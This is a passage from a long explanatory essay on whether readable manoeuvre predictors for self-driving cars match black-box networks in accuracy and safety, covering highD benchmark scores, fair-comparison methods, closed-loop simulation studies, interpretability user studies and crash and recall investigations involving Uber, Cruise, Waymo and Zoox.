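The three networks differ greatly in design but are within three points of each other at the shortest limit, which is consistent with the Rashomon argument. The LSTM is also tiny. If the published settings are literal, its two layers have two memory entries each, or about 360 learned numbers in total, compared with roughly 90,000 for the transformer. It is therefore a weak representative of LSTMs, yet it comes within 2.4 points of the transformer at three seconds.

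The settings affect accuracy as much as the architecture does. With one second of history and a six-second limit, a three-layer LSTM was 75.1% accurate and a two-layer one 81.4%. That 6.3-point gap is wider than the 3.8-point gap between the better LSTM and the best transformer, which was 85.2% accurate.

The last two columns come closest to showing directly how much readability reduces accuracy, because both versions use the same data and transition probabilities. Replacing the boosted trees with the Gaussian likelihoods lowers the score by 2 points at three seconds, 3.5 at four and about 12 at five. The Gaussian version is only partly readable with its usual 16 measurements. Its scores are also erratic: it does slightly better at six seconds than at five, even though the task is harder.

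Comparing these columns with the transformer's is less reliable. Kılınç and colleagues copied the transformer's scores from the earlier paper and imitated the sampling method without access to the code, so the test vehicles probably differ.

The comparison also included a single rule, which predicts a lane change when sideways speed passes a threshold. The rule came last when predicting three or more seconds ahead, but not at shorter horizons. Any study that reports high accuracy one or two seconds ahead should include this rule as a baseline.

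### F1 scores on highD by horizon

Several of the models described earlier have macro F1 scores published for each second before the lane change. Peng and colleagues retrained an LSTM and a "dual transformer" for comparison with LC-LLM. The dual transformer, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023, uses one transformer to predict the manoeuvre and another to predict the path.

| Model | 0 to 1 s | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 3 s | 3 to 4 s |
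|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LLM | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| Causal model | 96.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 89.3% |
| Dual transformer, retrained | 93.8% | 91.7% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| LSTM, retrained | 93.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 74.0% |

Other scores are for predictions made at fixed times before the manoeuvre. Manzour and colleagues report that the first knowledge-graph model scored 97.9% at one second, 98.0% at two, 93.6% at three and 66.5% at four. The dual transformer's original scores were 99.0% at one second and 91.8% at two. The later knowledge-graph model was scored over intervals instead, and its score fell from 95.5% in the last second before the manoeuvre to 76.0% between three and four seconds before it.

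The causal model's 10-point lead over a transformer at the longest horizon is doubtful evidence that transparency improves accuracy, because the dual transformer's scores varied between studies. One second ahead, it scored 99.0% in its designers' tests, but when Peng and colleagues retrained it, it scored 93.8% just after that point and 91.7% just before it. A change of team and set-up therefore moved the score by 5 to 7 points, more than the gap between the causal model and LC-LLM.

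Part of the gap may also come from the choice of threshold. Between three and four seconds ahead, the retrained LSTM caught only half of the left changes, but 95% of its left-change alarms were right. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more of them and probably had a higher F1 score, without any change to the network.

### Why these scores cannot settle the question

The studies share a dataset but not a task:

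| Study | Time zero | Split | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Vehicle's centre crosses the line | 50 recordings for training, 10 for testing | Text: two seconds of history, eight neighbours |
| Manzour and colleagues | Vehicle reaches the marking | By recording, 75 to 25 | 47 variables in words |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | Vehicle's centre crosses the line | By window | 36 numbers per frame, one to three seconds |
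| Shi and colleagues | Vehicle drifts 0.2 metres past the middle of its lane | By location | Tracks and calculated safety measures |

The training data can differ too. The 12-input knowledge-graph model learned from highD and a second dataset called CRASH.

A difference in time zero can reverse a ranking. With the 0.9-second gap from the earlier example, the causal model's interval from two to three seconds corresponds to about 2.9 to 3.9 seconds when measured from LC-LLM's time zero. The causal model scores 95.4% in that interval, and LC-LLM scores 93.0% between three and four seconds, so the causal model leads by 2.4 points instead of trailing by 3.7 as it does in the table. Real sideways speeds vary, so this doesn't establish that the causal model is better.

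Shi and colleagues measure prediction time from an even earlier point, close to the start of the sideways movement. Their best score three seconds ahead, 83.5%, may reflect a harder task rather than a worse model.

### How to make a fair comparison

A buyer can get a usable answer by running both models under one set of rules:

1. Fix the recordings, classes, time zero and horizons before training anything, and hold out whole recordings or, better, whole sites.
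2. Give both models the same measurements. Then train the black box a second time on the readable model's shorter list of features. If its accuracy drops to the readable model's level, the missing inputs explain the cost, and the readable form does not.
3. Spend as much effort on tuning the simple models as on tuning the network. The Markov models that Kılınç and colleagues built took less than two seconds to train on a laptop, so there is little excuse for a poorly tuned baseline.
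4. Train each model with several random seeds and report the average and the spread, not the best run.
5. Decide in advance how much accuracy a readable model may lose. Otherwise people tend to choose a margin that fits the result.
6. Compare the models vehicle by vehicle, and resample whole vehicles to find out how much of the difference could be chance.
7. Score rare and dangerous cases separately, with their own margin.

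Take a decision tree and a network, with invented results. highD has about 5,600 complete lane changes, and a quarter of them, 1,400, are in the held-out recordings. The buyer sets each model's threshold to give the same number of false alarms per hour, and will accept a loss of up to 2 points in recall. Each model makes one forecast per vehicle, two seconds before the vehicle reaches the marking:

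| | Tree catches the lane change | Tree misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Network catches it | 1,120 | 70 |
| Network misses it | 56 | 154 |

The network detects 1,190 lane changes (85%) and the tree 1,176 (84%), a loss of 1 percentage point. To test this difference, a program draws 1,400 vehicles at random from the original 1,400, allowing repeats. It scores both models on the draw, records the difference and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences range from a loss of about 2.6 points for the tree to a gain of 0.6.

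Comparing the models vehicle by vehicle makes the test more sensitive, because they agree on 1,274 vehicles and only the other 126 affect the difference. If the buyer had treated the two scores as coming from separate groups of vehicles, the range would have been much wider, from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.7.

Even the paired result is inconclusive, since a loss of 2.6 points would exceed the margin. The buyer can rotate the held-out quarter, training each model four times, until every lane change has been in a test set once. If the proportions stay the same across all 5,600, the range narrows to a loss of between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The tree is then probably a little worse than the network, but by an acceptable amount. (Vehicles in one recording share the same traffic, so if results vary a lot between recordings, the program should resample whole recordings. This usually gives a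 wider range.)

The choice of seed could easily have hidden this. Suppose five copies of the network, each trained with a different seed, catch 84.2%, 84.6%, 85.0%, 85.4% and 85.8% of the lane changes. The tree would appear to lose between 0.2 and 1.8 points, depending on which copy a supplier reports.

The buyer then looks at the dangerous cases. Suppose 140 of the 5,600 lane changes are cut-ins that would force the ego vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The network catches 119 of them (85%) and the tree 105 (75%). If 21 were caught only by the network and 7 only by the tree, the range for the loss is about 3 to 17 points. That whole range exceeds the 2-point margin, so the tree fails on the dangerous cases even though it passes overall.

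A readable model has the advantage that an engineer can trace why it missed the 21 cut-ins that only the network caught. If most of them end at a leaf whose rules don't include the distance to the end of the lane, adding that distance as a feature may close the gap. Rudin sees this cycle of reading, correcting and retraining as another reason readable models can catch up in accuracy. The corrected tree then needs a test on new recordings, because the engineer used the old ones to design it.

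### Distilling a network into a tree

Distillation is a middle course in which an accurate network, the teacher, helps to train a simpler model, the student. The engineer first trains the network as usual and runs it on many traffic scenes. The tree then learns to match the network's probabilities, or a mixture of those and the recorded outcomes:

target = α × teacher's probability + (1 − α) × recorded outcome

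If the driver changed lanes to the left and the teacher gave that manoeuvre a probability of 0.7, then with α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

The teacher's probabilities help because a single outcome contains little information. Suppose 10 training vehicles reach one leaf of the tree and 3 of them change lane. The leaf's estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 points. If the teacher's probabilities for those vehicles vary by about 10 points around their average, the standard error of that average is about 3 points. The tree can therefore make finer distinctions from the same recordings. The teacher can also label scenes with no known outcome, such as simulated merges.

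Brewitt and colleagues cite earlier work, outside driving, in which distilled trees were more accurate than trees trained from scratch, and they suggest distillation for GRIT as future work. No one appears to have published results for a distilled manoeuvre predictor, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy gap distillation would close. It cannot remove the limits of a short tree or a short list of features.

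The safety value depends on which model the car uses. If the tree makes the predictions, its explanations are faithful and a solver can prove properties of it, as with GRIT. If the network makes them, the tree provides only a post-hoc explanation.

A distilled tree can also learn the mistakes of its teacher network. If the network treats a car ahead as a sign of a red light, the tree will learn the same shortcut, and its close agreement with the network would then be a flaw. In the tree, though, the shortcut would appear as a test that an engineer can find and remove.

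## Testing whether transparency makes driving safer

Removing a shortcut from a tree should improve its forecasts, but it won't necessarily reduce crashes. Recorded traffic can't be used to test whether it does, because the vehicles in a recording behave the same way whatever the predictor forecasts. In the slip-road scene, a forecast that the target will merge in front makes the ego vehicle slow down, which opens the gap and makes the merge more likely. If the forecast is that the target will wait, the ego vehicle keeps its speed and closes the gap. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, whereas in a closed-loop test the car acts on the forecast and the traffic responds.

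### Better forecasts, same driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues ran eight trajectory predictors in a simulator with two planners and 50 scenarios per predictor. A predictor's average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with its driving score, which combined safety, speed and smoothness. The error measured during the simulated drives predicted the driving score much better.

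The predictors' computing time also affected the results. With the better planner running in real time, a formula that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity scored 0.753 and an LSTM scored 0.644. When the simulator allowed 30 times as long for each step, the formula scored 0.761 and the LSTM 0.766. The formula is as readable as a predictor can be, but its real-time advantage came from speed. It took 1 millisecond against the LSTM's 10, which left the planner more time to search for a good path.

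Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar comparison in 50 scenes chosen because the ego vehicle had to interact with someone. Their simple planner considers only the most probable forecast for each road user, while their contingency planner prepares for several. The "perfect forecast" in the table replays what the other road users really did:

| Predictor | Path error in simulation | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Overall score, contingency planner |
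|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR, 65 million weights | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, cut to 9 million | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
| Simple motion formulas | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% | 0.748 |

With the simple planner, even perfect forecasts led to collisions in 12% of scenes, so changing the planner did more for safety than changing the predictor. With the contingency planner, the readable formulas had only two fewer collisions than the full MTR, with each scene counting for 2 percentage points. The formulas had the lowest overall score, which also counts progress and comfort. This is one of the few closed-loop comparisons between readable and black-box predictors, and it is too small to show which is better.

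Planners show the same pattern. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop score in published results for seven driving models. Scores that penalise collisions and leaving the road correlated much better with closed-loop score across eight models. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a textbook planner using perception from UniAD, an end-to-end model, drove better than UniAD's own learned planner. This result is encouraging for readable software, although the simulator did not penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

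### The merging simulations

In simulated merges published in October 2026, Manzour and colleagues connected the 12-input knowledge-graph predictor to a car's controls in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A target vehicle catches up with a slower one and cuts into the ego vehicle's lane. The team compared three strategies:

- In reactive driving, the ego vehicle ignores the target until it enters the ego vehicle's lane, and then brakes.
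- In anticipatory braking, the software treats the target as already in its predicted lane, so the ego vehicle starts braking before the merge.
- In lateral avoidance, the ego vehicle uses the same forecast but moves into a free lane.

The software calculates each lane's risk by adding up 1/TTC for the relevant vehicles in that lane, where TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and picks the lane with the lowest risk. If a vehicle predicted to merge into the ego vehicle's lane has a TTC of 4 seconds, and another vehicle in that lane has a TTC of 10 seconds, the lane's risk is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. A neighbouring lane with one vehicle at a TTC of 20 seconds has a risk of 0.05, so the ego vehicle moves there.

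| | Reactive | Anticipatory braking | Lateral avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Start of response, before the time of the reactive collision | 0.97 s | About 3.5 s | About 3.5 s |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.015 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Peak deceleration before impact | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Passenger vibration estimate | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

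The forecast gave the car about 2.5 seconds more to respond. Peak deceleration before impact was 31.5% lower with anticipatory braking and 91.0% lower with lateral avoidance. Anticipatory braking hardly improved estimated passenger comfort, which is based on an international standard for vibration.

Each strategy had three runs, but the published figures come from one representative run of each, so they don't show how much the results varied or how many of the nine runs ended in a collision. The road had three lanes for lateral avoidance but only two for the other two strategies, so part of the 91.0% reduction comes from having an extra lane to move into.

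The reactive car was a weak baseline, since even a simple rule based on sideways speed would have recovered some of the 2.5 seconds. The study also tested only scenes in which the target merged, so it cannot show how often the predictor would make the car brake for a merge that never happened.

The larger problem is that the study provides no evidence about transparency. It supports early prediction, but it only compares prediction with no prediction and doesn't test a black-box model. The car acted on the predicted lane and made no use of the reasons behind it, so an LSTM that gave the same forecasts at the same moments would have produced the same drive.

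Transparency can affect safety only indirectly. Training a network to have readable features might happen to improve its driving, or a person might inspect the model, find a fault and fix it.

### Fewer infractions after training for sparse features

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested the effect of training. They started from TCP, a network that drives from one front camera. Its image layers produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the picture the network responds to each learned pattern. The pair added a term to the training that rewards the maps for responding to different places:

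diversity = Σ over positions of the largest share that any map gives to that position

Each map's shares add up to one, and the method scales them by how active the map is. Suppose there are two equally active maps and two positions. If both maps give 0.9 to the left position and 0.1 to the right, the diversity is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If one map gives 0.9 to the left and the other gives 0.9 to the right, the diversity is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Training pushes the network towards the second arrangement, in the hope that each map will concentrate on something a person can recognise.

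They tested the network on a public set of routes called LAV and on the secret routes of the CARLA Leaderboard. The figures are events per kilometre:

| Event | LAV, original | LAV, diverse features | Leaderboard, original | Leaderboard, diverse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Running a red light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
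| Missing a stop sign | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Total infractions fell by about a fifth on the LAV routes and by almost a third on the Leaderboard, although some kinds became more common. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn say the new model missed more stop signs because it drove faster, whereas the original drove hesitantly and often slowed enough to satisfy the rule by accident.

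The researchers conclude that better interpretability goes with safer driving, but their evidence that the model became more interpretable is mixed. In one simulated town, heatmaps of the new network covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 9%. Yet only about 2% of the highlighted area fell on those objects, both before and after. The highlighted area must therefore have grown, probably to at least twice its former size. A larger highlighted area would be expected to cover more of these objects anyway, and it is odd evidence for features that are supposed to be localised.

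The heatmaps were also only weakly related to the steering. The network computes steering in two ways, and the strength of the heatmap accounted for 3.5% of the variation in the first and 1.5% in the second. The original network's heatmap had accounted for about 5% in the second.

The safer driving is more likely to have come from regularisation, which means adding a term to the training that stops a network from fitting accidental patterns in its data. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn describe their diversity term that way. The driving score moved erratically as they reduced the term's weight in tenfold steps: 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Four of these six scores were worse than the 53.1 that the original network achieved on the same routes without the term. If the benefit came from readability, we might expect more weight on the term to help, at least up to a point.

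The pair chose the setting that performed best on the LAV routes, so the LAV result is biased upward. The Leaderboard gain of 12 points, from 58.6 to 70.7, avoids this bias because the Leaderboard's routes are secret. But different teams' versions of the original network have scored 48, 58 and 69 there, and that 21-point spread is wider than the gain.

To help separate the two explanations, engineers could train the same network with an ordinary regulariser as a control. One option is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not make features readable. If infractions fell just as much, readability would not be the cause. Nobody in this study also used the heatmaps to find and repair a fault, the main safety benefit that advocates of readable models expect.

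### Whether readers catch the model's mistakes

The results of the best-known experiment on this question counted against transparency. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The model used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

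The 1,250 participants in the first experiment each estimated the prices of twelve apartments. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. For the one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price than participants who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

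As expected, people who saw the transparent two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates, so knowing how the model worked apparently did not help them judge when to overrule it.

Two further experiments suggest that this probably happened because the formula took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who had seen it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared.

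This is a serious warning for anyone who plans to show a safety driver the rules behind each forecast in real time. It applies less directly to an audit. The participants were members of the public judging one price at a time, and the experiment didn't ask them to look for faults in the model itself. An auditor does look for those faults and can try any input. An engineer auditing this model would probably notice the $350,000 per bathroom within minutes, then check what happened with three bathrooms.

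Studies of whether explanations help people check models have had mixed results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people trying to identify defective models were given scores for each input, like those from SHAP and LIME, but relied mainly on the models' predictions. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), explanations helped Facebook staff tell true alarms from false ones in 86% of cases, but only three people took part. Both studies tested post-hoc explanations, so neither shows how well engineers find faults in a model they can read directly.

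The road tests of CW-Net described earlier involved a safety driver and real faults, but CW-Net's explanations both helped and misled people.

### Trust is a different outcome

Many studies of explanations in cars measure how passengers feel. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives with spoken and written explanations. Each participant saw the same drive three times, once with a correct explanation, once with a wrong reason, and once with both the action and the reason wrong. In the second version, for example, the car announced that it was braking for a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian. The driving was correct every time, but average confidence in it fell from 5.2 out of 10 to 3.7 and then to 2.8.

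That reaction makes some sense, since a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may well drive badly in other situations. But the study had no driving faults for people to find, so it measured how explanations affect trust, not whether they help people detect errors.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. On one drive, the car gave vague explanations, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van, which would hide most recognition errors. On the other two, it gave specific explanations, of which either 5% or 50% revealed an error. The errors never affected the driving. Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. Average anxiety was 2.8 out of 7 in both cases, and 3.9 when half the explanations revealed an error.

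A supplier could therefore reassure passengers by making its explanations less informative. For a safety case, the useful measure is whether people doubt the right forecasts. Suppose a safety driver reviews 100 forecasts, 10 of them wrong. These results are invented:

| | Wrong forecasts questioned | Correct forecasts questioned | Share of doubts that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 31% |
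| Explanation that lowers trust | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 18% |
| Explanation that reveals faults | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 40% |

Both explanations raise the number of errors the driver catches from four to six. The first does so by making the driver suspicious of everything, which on the road would lead to many needless interventions. A study that reports only trust, or only errors caught, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

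### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment on driving predictors would need to cover the whole chain, from reading a model to preventing a collision. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a useful starting point: a shared collection of models with deliberately planted faults, so that researchers know what there is to find. For manoeuvre predictors, the experiment could run as follows:

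1. Train a decision tree and a neural network on the same recordings and the same named inputs, and tune them until their accuracy matches. Delay the faster one so that the planner receives both forecasts at the same time.
2. Plant faults by altering the training data. One version might learn from recordings without any merges by lorries, and another from recordings in which late merges carry the label "keep lane". Keep only faults that pass an ordinary accuracy test and cause a similar number of extra collisions in both models. Include some models with no planted fault.
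3. Assign experienced engineers at random to one of three groups. One gets the tree and can read it. Another gets the same tree sealed, so that they can run it but not look inside. The last gets the network with full access, including tools for deletion tests, Shapley values and probes.
4. Give every auditor the same time, say four hours per model. Before they start, ask them to write down what a good predictor should do in a list of unusual merges, since this kind of preparation helped in the apartment experiments.
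5. Have judges who don't know the auditor's group score each report. A fault counts as found only if the report names the cause and the traffic in which it matters. The judges also count false reports.
6. Pass the reports to a separate team, which gets a fixed time to repair each model.
7. Run the models in simulation before and after repair, with the same planner and the same scenes, and count the collisions.

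The sealed tree is the most important part of this design. Trees and networks differ in many ways besides readability, and matching cannot remove all of those differences. But the open and sealed trees make identical forecasts and contain identical faults, so any difference between those two groups must come from being able to read the model. Buyers can then use the comparison between the open tree and the network to decide which to choose when good audit tools exist for both.

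The group with the sealed tree should have good testing tools, because weak ones would bias the comparison in favour of transparency. Automated testing finds many failures, but it can miss most of them when computing time is limited. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a method that concentrates on risky moments found 73 collisions in one setting, while an exhaustive search found 271.

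If auditors with the open tree find 60% of the faults and the others find 40%, the experiment needs about 95 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who examines six faulty models makes six attempts, but these are not independent because some auditors are better than others. Allowing for a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement to about 141 attempts, or 24 auditors, per group. Three groups would need 72 engineers for about three working days each, plus time for the fault-free models. This is expensive for a university but affordable for a large carmaker or a regulator.

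The number of collisions in a simulation can depend on how the other traffic behaves. In *AETHER* (2026), replaying recorded traffic around four planners led to a collision in 39% to 47% of drives. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault. They happened because recorded vehicles ran into an ego vehicle that had left its original path. When the other vehicles could react, collisions of this kind fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched drives, while the number of collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly. The experiment should therefore use reactive traffic and count only collisions that the ego vehicle causes.

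The test also needs far more than three runs. If a fault raises the collision rate in merges from 2% to 6%, detecting the increase takes roughly 370 runs of each version. The test should measure progress and needless braking as well, because a repair that makes the driving overly cautious will prevent collisions without improving the forecasts. Tao and colleagues edited the internal features of driving networks in 16 simulated crash cases and found that edits that prevented the collision sometimes made the driving worse.

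If the auditors with the open tree found more faults than those with the sealed one, and their repaired models then had fewer collisions, that would be direct evidence, at least in simulation, that readability makes driving safer. If both groups found about the same number of faults, the sceptics would be right that good testing is enough. The auditors with the open tree might also find more faults but prevent no more collisions, because the extra faults were harmless. Counting faults alone would not reveal this, so the experiment has to continue through repair and simulation.

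Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and auditors who know that faults exist will look harder than usual. A follow-up could use a predictor that a company is about to deploy. Auditors would record their findings before deployment. After the first year of driving, the company would check how many of the predictor's failures the auditors had foreseen.

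## What crash investigations and approval rules ask for

No company appears to have published a check of that kind. The closest public evidence comes from American crash reports and recall filings, several of which trace a failure to a wrong forecast. A developer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, even if every car already has the corrected software.

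### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, examined how the software had forecast her movements. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software worked in four steps:

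1. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.
3. It combined the goal with the object's past positions to generate possible paths.
4. If the class changed, it ignored the past positions and started again.

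The software kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it discarded her past positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
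| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.9 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The last column applies the braking formula from the slip-road scene to the car's recorded speeds. Gentle braking would have been enough when the radar first detected the pedestrian. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car needed to brake harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such emergencies the software also delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. It was then designed to slow the car gradually and alert the operator at the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated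 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, so the forecast was only one of several failures.

The investigators built the timeline from Uber's summary of the logged classes and predicted paths, along with a playback of the sensor data. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. When the company replayed the crash data through a newer version, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the past positions contributed.

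This case weakens the argument that readable models prevent crashes, because people could read the rules that failed, although the NTSB notes that the full prediction process was more complex. An auditor who asked what happens to a forecast when an object's class changes would have found the flaw before anyone was hurt. Either nobody asked, or nobody acted on the answer. A readable predictor makes such questions easy to answer, but a company still has to assign someone to ask them.

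### Three recalls after wrong forecasts

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and the rear section would follow. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late.

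A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, so the cars had driven with it for ten weeks. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the crash and later recalled 300 of them. It reported that the problem would not recur, but did not say what it had changed in the predictor or how it had tested the change.

A readable predictor could have helped here, because an engineer could have used a solver to prove that the forecast speed always falls when the visible part of a vehicle is braking. But the team would first have had to think of vehicles in which one part can block the view of another, and once it had, it could have tested the same scene in simulation instead.

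On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car collided with the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car collided with the pickup too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a possible error in predicting the pickup's motion. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and later recalled 444 vehicles.

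The report doesn't include the forecast. The pickup was facing backwards, so a model that relied on which way a vehicle points could easily have gone wrong, but that is a guess. The form lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

The second collision matters when counting failures because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers would probably not have misjudged the same pickup. A rare fault can therefore cause several crashes in quick succession when an unusual vehicle drives through a city with a large robotaxi fleet.

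A different kind of prediction error led Zoox to recall 270 vehicles and update their software. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, an empty Zoox robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped to give way and the two collided (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph.

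A car that creeps out of a driveway may pull out or wait, so either forecast is reasonable. The error was assigning too high a probability to one of them. A planner may steer towards the space behind the car if the predictor gives a 95% chance that it will keep moving, but should leave room for it to stop if the chance is 60%. Interpretable models can have this calibration fault too, as the overconfident hidden Markov model for highD did. To diagnose it, investigators need the predictor's probabilities, because from a log of the most likely path they could tell only that the forecast was wrong.

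### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing down. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a bad interaction between an existing feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo introduced the new method in a release dated 20 August. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

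Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. By 17 November every affected car had an update that prioritised waiting for the bus over clearing its path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The new forecasts may have been more accurate on average than the old ones, and Waymo doesn't report that they were less accurate. An audit of the predictor alone could have missed the fault, no matter how readable the predictor was. A test of the whole car at a stopped school bus would have been more likely to catch it.

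That explanation covers only the incidents up to mid-November 2025. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on. From outside, this looked like the earlier failures, but the known error was the remote assistant's. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

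NHTSA's investigation began with a media account of one car that failed to stay stopped for a bus, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA (2025) reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before. On 9 November 2026 it opened a further inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA will try to find out why. The record supports a prediction change as one cause of the first group of incidents, but it does not yet show what caused the later ones.

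Two other Waymo cases should not be counted as prediction failures for now. In January 2026 a car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) gave no cause when it opened its investigation. The other case is a 2026 recall over construction zones. According to NHTSA's notice, the planned remedy is for the car to detect such zones and avoid entering them, which suggests a problem with recognising the road layout rather than forecasting other drivers.

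### Whether logs were enough

None of these documents mentions anyone examining how a learned model works internally. Uber's logs were enough to find the wrong forecasts. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox don't describe how they found the faults, but they had new software ready within two to nine days of their collisions, so finding the fault was probably not the main difficulty. After a crash, a good record of the predictor's forecasts seems to provide most of the diagnostic benefit that advocates claim for interpretable models.

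A log shows which forecast was wrong and when, but not why. In the Tempe case, the design rules supplied the reason. To find it for a neural network, engineers would have to run deletion tests, which remove parts of the recorded input to see how the forecast changes. They could also train the network on more scenes like the one it got wrong, without finding the reason. This is quick, but it may fix only scenes that closely resemble the crash, and none of the filings gives evidence that such a repair works in other scenes.

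These cases also make logs look more effective than they are, because a company would not report a failure as a prediction fault if it never found the cause. The companies wrote the recall reports themselves, and no outsider appears to have publicly checked them as the NTSB checked Uber's account.

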